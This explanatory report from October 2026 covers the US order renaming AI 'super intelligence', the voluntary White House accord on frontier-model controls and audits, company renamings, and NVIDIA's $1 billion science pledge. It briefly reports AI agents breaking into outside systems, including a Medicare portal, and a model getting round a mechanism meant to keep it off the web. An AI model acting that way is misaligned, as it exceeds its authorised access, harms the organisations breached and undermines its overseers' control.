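# Tech companies and the White House's "super intelligence" name for AI, October 2026

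## What "superintelligence" meant, and the order of 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI). The change drew attention because researchers and technology companies already used "superintelligence", without the space, for something much narrower, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. The order did not bind companies, but within two weeks executives at several of the largest had adopted the government's term.

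### The two terms

"Artificial intelligence" is the older term. The mathematician John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. They worked from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The workshop met in the summer of 1956. The field kept the name through every later change of method, and the term has covered theorem provers, chess computers, junk-mail filters and the language models behind today's chatbots.

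Congress defined "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the definition is now in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, the term means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have defined. Such a system uses input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options for information or action. The definition sets no level of ability, so it covers both a program that recommends films and the most capable model.

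Superintelligence, by contrast, refers to a level of ability. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word familiar outside the field, defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster, because it is good only at chess, and a system that matches a competent professional at every task, because it does not greatly exceed human performance. The definition does not specify how a superintelligence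 would be built. Bostrom allowed for a mind like a human one running much faster, a very large number of lesser minds working together, and a mind that thinks better in some qualitative way.

Much of Bostrom's book concerns the possibility that people could not control such a system, and the word has been associated with that worry ever since. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and until the public strongly supports it. The signers wanted to stop one kind of system, which did not yet exist, and did not object to software such as translation tools.

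In the September order, the administration gave the entire field of AI, including parts nowhere near the threshold of superintelligence, almost the same name as that threshold. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, objected that the label conflates a theoretical future system with the language models and image generators already on sale. The two terms are easy to confuse. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, uses the two-word form in the body of the article, but the summary above it says agencies are adopting "superintelligence", in one word. The abbreviations are also similar, since writers often shorten superintelligence to ASI, for artificial superintelligence. A reader who knows only the government's usage could mistake a petition against superintelligence for a demand to stop AI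 altogether.

### How companies used the word before the order

Companies had been using "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense, or a similar one, for several years. In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a team to work out how humans could control systems much smarter than themselves. It said it used the term "superintelligence" rather than "artificial general intelligence" (roughly, human-level ability across most tasks) to stress a much higher level of capability. Ilya Sutskever, who had led that team with Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month founded a start-up, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders announced that they would build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before it.

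The larger firms followed in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gathered the company's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June and told staff that superintelligence was coming into sight. In November Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, formed the MAI Superintelligence Team. He wrote of a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced systems that serve people and stay within limits.

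All of these names described a goal. None of the companies claimed that the products it was selling were superintelligent, and Meta's chatbot was still called Meta AI after the laboratory behind it was renamed. A firm that wrote "superintelligence" in October 2026 might only have been continuing its earlier usage. The better signs that it had adopted the government's vocabulary are the two-word spelling, the abbreviation SI, and above all the use of either for ordinary products and programmes that the firm had called AI a few weeks earlier.

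### From the UN speech to the order

Trump announced the new name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 22 September, a week before he signed the order. About half an hour in, after a passage against immigration, he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He dismissed the warnings of AI safety advocates by likening them to warnings about climate change, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, reported both the renaming and the rejection of regulation.

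Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported that Trump told the assembly US documents would use the new name, and that he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. He complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. "It is not fake. It's actually amazing," Mills quotes him as saying. He was objecting to the word's everyday connotation, whereas McCarthy and his colleagues used it to mean that people had made the thing, without casting doubt on whether it was real.

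On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, addressed the UN Security Council. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), he described the technology as an opportunity for economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. He also pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and giving law enforcement tools against harmful uses.

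Trump then put the name to a vote on Truth Social, the social network he owns a large part of. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence", the only other option, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. This is weak evidence of public support for the change, because only Trump's own audience was likely to see the poll and it did not offer the option of keeping "artificial intelligence". Trump had also already told the General Assembly that the technology would be renamed, so the poll could not have decided that question. Stanciuc adds that the order cites no other consultation, which would leave out the standards bodies, research agencies and lawyers who work with the existing term every day.

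Trump signed the order the following Tuesday, after a White House lunch with technology executives. Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that he said beforehand, "We're going to be renaming it Super Intelligence — officially renaming it." The White House posted the text of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), online at 5.17 that afternoon in Washington.

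### What the order requires

The order's main clause requires executive departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and "AI" with "SI", in their letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes, according to Wiley Rein's summary. Mills and Stanciuc both point out that the government must also stop recognising the old terms where the rule applies. In practice, this means an agency cannot use both names in a new press release. Wiley Rein expects the new term to spread to solicitations, guidance and procurement papers, and notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's voluntary standards for AI, had already announced that it was updating its communications.

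The order uses the existing definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) to define super intelligence, so for now SI means exactly what AI meant in federal law the day before. Dickey therefore calls the immediate change linguistic, not a wholesale rewrite of the law. Because the statute sets no level of ability, the film recommender now counts as super intelligence when a federal agency writes about it.

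The change is not retroactive. Existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts and grants keep their wording, as do technical documents that agencies have already issued. Open Magazine also lists historical archival records. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a 2023 guide that many companies follow, therefore needs no new title, though agencies may choose to revise old documents. A federal contract from 2025 will still use "AI", but a new letter about it may use "SI".

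All of this applies only to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Presidents routinely put this phrase into executive orders, so Stanciuc reads a little too much into it by taking it as an admission that the order may not reach very far. But the order's reach is limited, because a president cannot amend a statute by order, and Congress has written the old term into many laws. The chapter of the US Code that holds the definition also provides for a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, an Artificial Intelligence Center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and an artificial intelligence research programme at the Department of Energy, according to the table of contents on GovInfo, the government's site for official publications. An agency can use "super intelligence" in its reports on these bodies, but only Congress can change their names in law.

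The last main clause deals with that problem by giving Kratsios, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of SI. He must consult other agencies as appropriate, consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the one in section 9401(3), and recommend any further executive action needed to put the definition into effect. Wiley Rein expects the themes of his Security Council speech to shape the proposal, and says it could affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal AI research at NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, among others.

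This is the only part of the order that could lead to a change in the law, and its effect would depend largely on what the draft contains. If Congress kept the present wording and changed only the name, the same systems would fall under the same programmes. If it adopted a definition closer to the technical sense, with some threshold of ability, simpler systems could drop out of every programme whose scope depends on section 9401(3). Mills adds that in either case international standards bodies and state legislatures would go on using "artificial intelligence", and compliance departments would have to deal with a mismatch that is now only a matter of style.

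### The administration's reasons

The administration argues in the order that the technology has outgrown a name from 70 years ago. In a passage that Open Magazine quotes, it says that frontier systems, the most capable current models, "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and goes on to mention science, medicine and creativity. According to Stanciuc, the White House makes a similar point in its fact sheet, saying that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

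The argument has some historical basis, because McCarthy and his colleagues did write of machines simulating intelligence, but it fits the order less well. Congress had already left imitation out of the legal definition, which does not mention human intelligence. The abilities of frontier systems would support a new name for those systems, but the order renames everything the statute covers, however modest.

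Reporters also saw political reasons for the order. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development. Mills sees a message to rivals, especially China, and quotes Trump's claim that the United States is "the world leader in Super Intelligence". The UN speech lends some support to both readings, since Trump brought up the new name while rejecting international control of the technology. But the order does not change any rule about how anyone may build or use an AI system. Liam Lafferty, the founder of a small software company, criticized this, telling Mills's readers that the rebranding could turn a problem of governance into an exercise in branding and draw attention away from accountability, privacy and security.

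### Private companies

The order instructs executive departments and agencies. It puts no duty on private companies, and a firm that never adopts the term faces no penalty under it. This includes federal contractors, whose existing contracts the order does not change. In practice, Dickey expects organisations to see "SI" in agency materials while statutes, state laws, contracts, vendor questionnaires and their own policies still use "AI". She advises them on how to manage both terms and does not suggest replacing every "AI" with "SI".

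Trump's renaming orders can have effects beyond their formal scope. Stanciuc counts AI as the third thing Trump has renamed, after a gulf and a lake. His January 2025 order on the Gulf of Mexico also instructed only federal officials, but the next month the White House shut the Associated Press out of some presidential events because it would not make "Gulf of America" its standard name for the water. Companies deciding what to call their products in October 2026 could have had that episode in mind, though it concerned a news organisation and the September order contains no similar threat.

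Some early coverage did not clearly distinguish the order from the accord, a voluntary statement of the companies' commitments. Stanciuc describes a two-page document that Trump posted on Truth Social under the order's title, with his signature and those of six technology leaders on the second page, which could suggest that the executives had signed the order. They had signed the accord, which Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, correctly reported as separate.

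## The companies' accord with the White House and the first renaming, 29 September to 8 October

The accord came out of a lunch that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted in the East Room of the White House on 29 September. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), which drew on an RSVP list obtained beforehand, reports that 31 people had accepted. Nineteen of the guests it names came from business. The heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, NVIDIA and the data-software firm Palantir accepted, as did Musk, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the company's annual conference in San Francisco. Most of the others ran chipmakers (AMD, Broadcom, Micron) or software and security firms, or were investors, such as Trump's former "AI czar"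 David Sacks. The ten officials included Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Kratsios, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is not on the list. Isenstadt and Curi name 29 people besides Trump and Johnson, so they left out at most two of the 31, and they probably would not have left out someone as well known as Benioff.

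The companies arrived under some pressure. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman had called for more government oversight in the preceding weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*). Amodei had also dined privately with Trump on the Sunday before. AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside systems, and OpenAI's had breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Trump had treated warnings of catastrophe as a hoax, and Johnson opposed both a pause in development and heavy regulation.

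After the lunch, Trump said the executives agreed with him. He told reporters he believed in "tremendous self-regulation" and added that the Department of Justice and the FBI already provided regulation too (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). They had also discussed local opposition to data centres, and Trump said the companies would work to win over the towns where they build. The agreement was less complete than he suggested. A chief executive who attended said Amodei had raised safety concerns during the talks, and Alex Karp of Palantir had told CNBC on his way in that the industry must take responsibility for the dangers it knows about.

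### What the companies promised

Trump posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social late that day. The text takes up one page and the signatures another, so some reporters call it a one-page document and others a two-page one.

The idea for the accord seems to have come from the industry. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed it to Trump at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. If so, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the president a little too much credit by writing that the White House "secured" the commitments.

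The signatories begin from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and in a way that earns public trust. They then set out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino gives the fullest account of them:

- The company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned (that is, whether they behave as intended), both during training and after release. The risks to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
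- An internal team should check that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and should see to it that the company fixes any problems.

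The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to following the measures regardless.

American listed companies handle their accounts in much the same way. Managers run internal controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of independent directors hears from all of them. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 backs that system with criminal penalties, and a public board inspects the outside auditors. The tech companies adopted the structure without either safeguard. The board committee could also be less independent at some firms than at others. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can therefore replace the directors who would oversee the company's models.

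It is unclear to whom the companies made these promises. Trump signed too, but the commitments give the government no role in checking them. In remarks quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and the companies' customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend". But in Mascellino's account, the auditors report to the board committee, and no report goes to a federal agency or the public. A customer would have to trust what the company said its auditor had found. Mascellino also gives no deadline for putting the four layers in place, so it would be hard to say that a signatory was late.

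The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it contains no legally binding rules. Trump also compared it to "a constitution", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The comparison is odd because courts enforce constitutions. General law might still apply to the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has with companies that ignored their own privacy policies. A case over the accord would be harder to bring, because words such as "robust" and "independent" leave a company plenty of room to argue that it has complied.

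Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that the leading laboratories already had guardrails like those in the first layer. Those guardrails do not always work. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had got round an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. The clause about unintended hacking therefore covers something that had recently happened at three of the six companies.

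In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, gave the Biden White House a similar set of voluntary commitments, among them testing by outside experts before release. NVIDIA and Salesforce joined them that September. The 2026 accord is also voluntary, but it goes further on how a company should organise its oversight, particularly at board level.

Participants disagreed about how much the accord had settled. In a post on X, Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to start "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, signed but stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, but added that it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests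 that he had kept the terms modest so that everyone could sign. Sundar Pichai of Google called the moment "historic and consequential". Basu reads the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

### Who signed

Six people signed for the companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the only one who was not a chief executive. The others were Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. Mascellino and Deutscher give the same six names, and Basu lists the same six companies. Musk's company had been calling itself SpaceXAI since July, but reporters were still calling it xAI.

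Stanciuc's report on the September order also gives these six names, in a way that could suggest they had signed the order itself. It links to the Truth Social post that Mascellino and Deutscher identify as the accord.

Neither Microsoft nor Salesforce signed. Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch without signing, although both had joined the 2023 commitments and both develop their own AI models. It is unclear why they didn't sign. Trump can't simply have wanted only the leading model developers, because NVIDIA signed and is mainly a chipmaker. Microsoft's Nadella attended the lunch, but Salesforce's Benioff was probably not invited.

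### Whether the accord covers the name

The accord's title includes the term "super intelligence", but the companies did not explicitly agree to start calling AI by that name, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. None of the accord's four layers concerns vocabulary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses the term more narrowly than the order does. Its commitments concern frontier models, whereas the order applies "super intelligence" to everything that US law calls artificial intelligence. A federal agency would therefore call a film recommender SI, but the recommender's maker has no duties under the accord.

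The companies' behavior over the next two weeks also suggests that the signatories had made no private agreement about the name. OpenAI, which signed the accord, declined to comment on the rebranding, as did three other companies with "AI" in their names, Scale AI, Character AI and Resolve AI, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). Salesforce and Microsoft, which had not signed, adopted the term. The accord therefore did not require the executives who adopted the term in October to do so. Signing did have one effect on usage, since it associated six of the industry's best-known names with the government's term on the day Trump made it official.

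### The Super Intelligence Force

Deutscher reports that on the day of the lunch, Trump told reporters he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and planned to name an "AI czar" by the end of the week. A few days later, he instead used Truth Social to announce a Super Intelligence Force with four leaders. The News International dates the announcement to 4 October. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* was online by ten o'clock that morning in Washington, so Trump may have posted the announcement late the night before.

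The Force is to coordinate the federal effort, in Trump's words, "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its mandate includes protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. It will also manage the government's dealings with the companies developing the technology, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Trump presented it as building on the accord, and said it would report directly to him and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

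The News International describes the Force as led by Clayton, but Open Magazine lists a leadership team of four:

- Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer, formerly a senior executive at Uber
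- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce, and before that a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz

Two of the four people coordinating the policy had spent much of their careers in or around Silicon Valley, so companies would be dealing with people who knew their business. Kratsios, whom the September order assigned to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress, was not one of the four and worked in a different part of the government.

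The Force gave the signatories their first official point of contact for the accord. Open Magazine does not report that the Force can inspect companies or punish them for breaking it. Ferguson's agency has such powers over deceptive practices in general, but Congress granted them before Trump created the Force. As announced, the Force is a coordinating body whose influence would depend on its access to the president.

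### SpaceXSI

Musk was the first signatory to promise to rename a company. On 4 October an X user asked whether he would follow Trump's suggestion and change SpaceXAI's name to SpaceXSI. He replied, "Yes, we will make that change" (The News International), but gave no date. He also wrote of the new term that "it's better", according to Siegler (2026) in *SIgh*, a technology industry column.

SpaceXAI is the part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX that develops the chatbot Grok. In his one-sentence reply, Musk did not specify what the name change would involve. He could change the logo and social media accounts quickly, but a new legal name would mean amending the company's registration and then updating contracts and official filings. Grok could keep its name because it does not contain "AI".

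The promise did not lead to an immediate change. A week later, on 11 October, Siegler was asking whether SpaceXAI was now SpaceXSI, and on 12 October Free Press Journal still described the new name as something Musk had said he would adopt. Neither reported a new legal name, a renamed product or an amended filing. The business had less to lose than most from another change, because it had taken its current name only in July and few customers can have grown attached to it. But the staff had also just been through one rebranding, and Musk may have been in no hurry to start another.

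Musk made the promise five days after the September order and four days before Trump's post about "the enemy", so he cannot have been reacting to that post. He was answering a question from a member of the public, and there is no sign that anyone in the government had asked him to. He had also sat at Trump's left at the lunch, with Huang on the other side, according to the seating chart Trump published. He may have answered as he did because he felt goodwill towards the president, liked the name or enjoys replying quickly on X, but we can't tell which from the reply.

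Some researchers objected to companies using the term at all. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, told the SF Standard, a San Francisco news site, that superintelligence means AI so far beyond human ability that it would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control. The objection applies especially to frontier labs. Few buyers will believe that office software is smarter than every human because its name includes "SI". In the government's sense of the term, "SpaceXSI" would mean the same as "SpaceXAI", but the company trains some of the most capable models in the world, so a reader could reasonably take the new name as a statement of what it is trying to build.

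Bezos only expressed a preference for the name. "I do like SI," he told Fox News, according to Siegler's column of 11 October, which does not date the interview. He no longer runs Amazon, and he did not announce a change at any company. Siegler still counts the remark as a sign of allegiance, partly because Bezos chose to make it on Fox News. It is weak evidence about Amazon, which did not join the accord reached five days before Musk's promise and had not renamed anything because of Bezos's preference.

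### Trump's "enemy" post

On Thursday 8 October Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House regards people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY!", The News International reports. He had by then spent more than two weeks promoting the new name, at the UN, in the online poll and through the order. He had mostly argued that the new name was better, but this post condemned people for using the old one.

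Several things suggest that it was not a serious threat. In the passage that The News International quotes, Trump names no company and describes no consequence. The post had no legal effect. Taken literally, it would also make enemies of many people the administration depends on, such as members of Congress, who still write the old term into statutes. Trump often exaggerates in his posts, and the capital letters and exclamation mark suggest that he was partly enjoying himself.

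But an executive could not safely assume that he was joking. Trump had used the same word in his first term, when he called news organisations "the enemy of the people". In his second, the White House restricted the Associated Press's access, including to the president's plane, in a dispute over the name of the Gulf of Mexico. A company with federal contracts, or with a merger or an export licence awaiting approval, would have had more to lose than the news agency did.

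Some commentators did take the post as a warning. The News International wrote two days later that two letters had become "a loyalty test", and Siegler called the term a "litmus test of fealty" to Trump. Siegler argues that the heads of the largest companies had little choice but to play along, because losing Trump's favour would hurt their businesses and shareholders. Siegler's example is Tim Cook, who courted Trump for years as head of Apple and still lost favour after declining to join one presidential trip. The argument is plausible, but Siegler infers the pressure from what the executives did and quotes none of them saying they felt it. The silence of OpenAI and the other companies with "AI" in their names fits this argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that companies with no plan to rename themselves saw nothing to gain from discussing the subject with a reporter.

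The strongest reason to take the post seriously is that Benioff renamed a Salesforce product the following day and Nadella published an essay using the new term the day after that. The post may have prompted both moves, but so may the momentum that Musk and others had already created, and a large company would not usually settle on a product name overnight.

### The sequence of events

- Tuesday 29 September: Trump hosts the lunch and signs the September order. He and six technology executives sign the accord, and he posts it on Truth Social late in the day.
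- Sunday 4 October: News of the Super Intelligence Force is out by the morning. Musk says that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI.
- Thursday 8 October: Trump publishes the "enemy" post. NVIDIA announces $1 billion for US science in the new vocabulary.
- Friday 9 October: Benioff announces that Salesforce's AIforce is now SIforce.
- Saturday 10 October: Nadella publishes an essay that uses "super intelligence".

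## NVIDIA's $1 billion commitment to US science, 8 October

On the day of Trump's "enemy" post, NVIDIA announced $1 billion of commitments to American science and described them partly in the government's new vocabulary. It made the announcement at "Science: A New Golden Age", a White House summit in Washington for officials, business leaders and scientists. NVIDIA designs most of the processors used to train large AI models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had signed the accord nine days earlier.

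The fullest account of the press release is by Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*. NVIDIA puts the value of the commitments at $1 billion and will spread them over five years. It wants to strengthen quantum computing, healthcare and energy security, and it named three uses for the money:

- supporting research at US universities
- funding US quantum computing, which exploits the physics of very small particles to attack some problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time
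- backing cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power over the internet) that serve government needs

NVIDIA did not say how much of the money goes to each use. Quantum computing is both a use and a goal, but none of the uses is specific to the goals of healthcare and energy security, so any benefit there would depend on what the universities and government agencies decide to work on.

### Where the new term appears

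The term appears most prominently in Huang's statement that "NVIDIA is putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists" to speed up breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials. The company also invited scientists to do joint research using its "super intelligence infrastructure", without capitals. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *英伟达未来5年将斥资10亿美元推动美国科学发展* (2026), NVIDIA presented all three uses as ways to advance "super intelligence" in US science and quantum computing. The site added "artificial intelligence" in brackets after the term, presumably because its readers would not otherwise have understood it.

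Some coverage shortened this to $1 billion for "super intelligence research". 杨's *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研，布局量子计算、医疗和能源安全* has almost exactly that phrase in Chinese. The shorthand is misleading because a reader who knows the technical sense of superintelligence would think NVIDIA was paying people to build or study systems far beyond human ability, and none of the three uses is about that. The phrase is not quite accurate in the government's sense either. The September order reused the legal definition of AI for SI, and a quantum computer does not meet that definition just by being a quantum computer. It would be more accurate to call the pledge $1 billion for computing in American science, much of it probably AI.

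NVIDIA nonetheless used the government's term for what it had recently called AI. In October 2025 it announced that it and its partners were building America's "AI infrastructure", including machines for two national laboratories (NVIDIA, 2025). A year later it offered scientists "super intelligence infrastructure", with no sign that it meant a different kind of hardware.

### The Genesis Mission

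Huang credited "President Trump's Genesis Mission" with starting a new golden age of discovery, and the pledge makes most sense as a contribution to that programme. Trump created the Genesis Mission by Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025, ten months before anyone in the government proposed a new name for AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order directed the Secretary of Energy to use the national laboratories to combine the country's scientists, supercomputers and research data in one system. The Department of Energy was to build a "closed-loop" platform, in which an AI model proposes an experiment, a laboratory or simulation runs it, and the model uses the results to propose the next one.

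The first money went mostly to the laboratories. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for projects, including $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to lead a consortium on AI models for science (Zhang, 2025). Some of the package went to programmes much older than the mission, such as the DIII-D fusion experiment in San Diego, which has run since the 1980s. Funding figures labelled Genesis can therefore include work that would have happened anyway.

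On 18 December NVIDIA and more than 20 other organisations joined the Genesis Mission by signing memorandums of understanding with the government, which Particle News describes as statements of intent to make later agreements, not service contracts. PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* puts the number at 24 and notes that some had only expressed interest. In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, universities and laboratories can form working groups and pool resources.

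By July the mission had expanded beyond the Energy Department, with more than 15 federal agencies taking part. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gave a total for their commitments that included datasets and research facilities as well as grants. GovCIO Media reported that the new participants included NASA, the War Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, and that the mission's list of scientific challenges had grown from 26 to 33.

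The department gave out its first 278 team awards that summer, after a call for proposals worth $293 million. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, explains that large teams had to include a private partner to apply. The department encouraged small teams to include one but did not require it. Companies were the largest group of participants, ahead of universities, national laboratories and non-profits.

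The government announced second-phase awards at the October summit. NVIDIA is a collaborator on several of them, in quantum computing, fusion, microelectronics and particle accelerator design. This does not mean that NVIDIA won the awards or will receive federal money from them. A collaborator might contribute engineers, software or time on its machines, and NVIDIA has not said whether it will count such contributions towards its $1 billion.

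### The eleven companies' $2.4 billion

The White House presented NVIDIA's pledge as part of a larger total. Wilkinson reports that eleven partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium. NVIDIA's share is 42%. AMD, its main American rival in AI processors, pledged $500 million, and OpenAI pledged $200 million. The other eight partners, including Anthropic and Google, account for the remaining $700 million, an average of about $88 million each. Wilkinson does not give Anthropic's or Google's amount.

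In July the Department of Energy (2026) had announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. The October total was much larger, and Wilkinson describes it as additional money. If it includes none of the July commitments, companies had promised the mission more than $3.2 billion within a year of its launch.

The White House counted the $1 billion in its total as tools and credits for a consortium, but NVIDIA said in its release that part of the money supports cloud providers and part funds quantum computing. Neither sounds much like credits for researchers. "AI tools and compute credits" may be a loose label for eleven different packages. The July commitments also included access to models, cloud infrastructure, staff expertise and some direct funding, so the consortium was already adding together different kinds of support.

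### What kind of promise it is

The news agency dpa-AFX, in *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026), wrote of "commitments valued at $1 billion", and the word "valued" suggests that at least part of the pledge is not cash. Huang called it an "investment", which could mean anything from a donation to a purchase of shares. The form matters because a billion dollars in computing time would differ from a billion in cash, both in what recipients get and in what it costs NVIDIA.

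| Form | What the recipient gets | What $1 million of it costs NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | Money for salaries, students or equipment, possibly including a rival's chips | $1 million |
| Equipment | Machines to keep, along with the bills for power and upkeep | The cost of making them, well below the selling price |
| Compute credits | Time on machines that someone else owns, usually with an expiry date | The cost of running the machines, which is lowest if they would have stood idle |
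| Investment | Capital, in exchange for shares or some other claim | Possibly nothing in the end, and NVIDIA may make a profit |

The university part is probably at least partly credits or equipment rather than cash, since 杨 describes it as helping research institutions get access to computing and "super intelligence infrastructure". Such access helps the many academic groups that can't afford enough processors to train a large model. It also benefits NVIDIA, because students who learn to program its chips tend to keep using them rather than do the work of moving their software to another maker's hardware.

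The quantum and cloud parts are more likely to include investments that could earn a return. NVIDIA's venture arm bought into several quantum computing companies in 2025. NVIDIA also owns shares in CoreWeave, a cloud provider that buys very large numbers of NVIDIA processors and signed one of the Genesis memorandums. If NVIDIA invested part of the $1 billion in a firm like CoreWeave, and the firm spent the money on NVIDIA processors, NVIDIA would get much of it back as revenue. NVIDIA has not said it will do this, but its announced terms do not rule it out.

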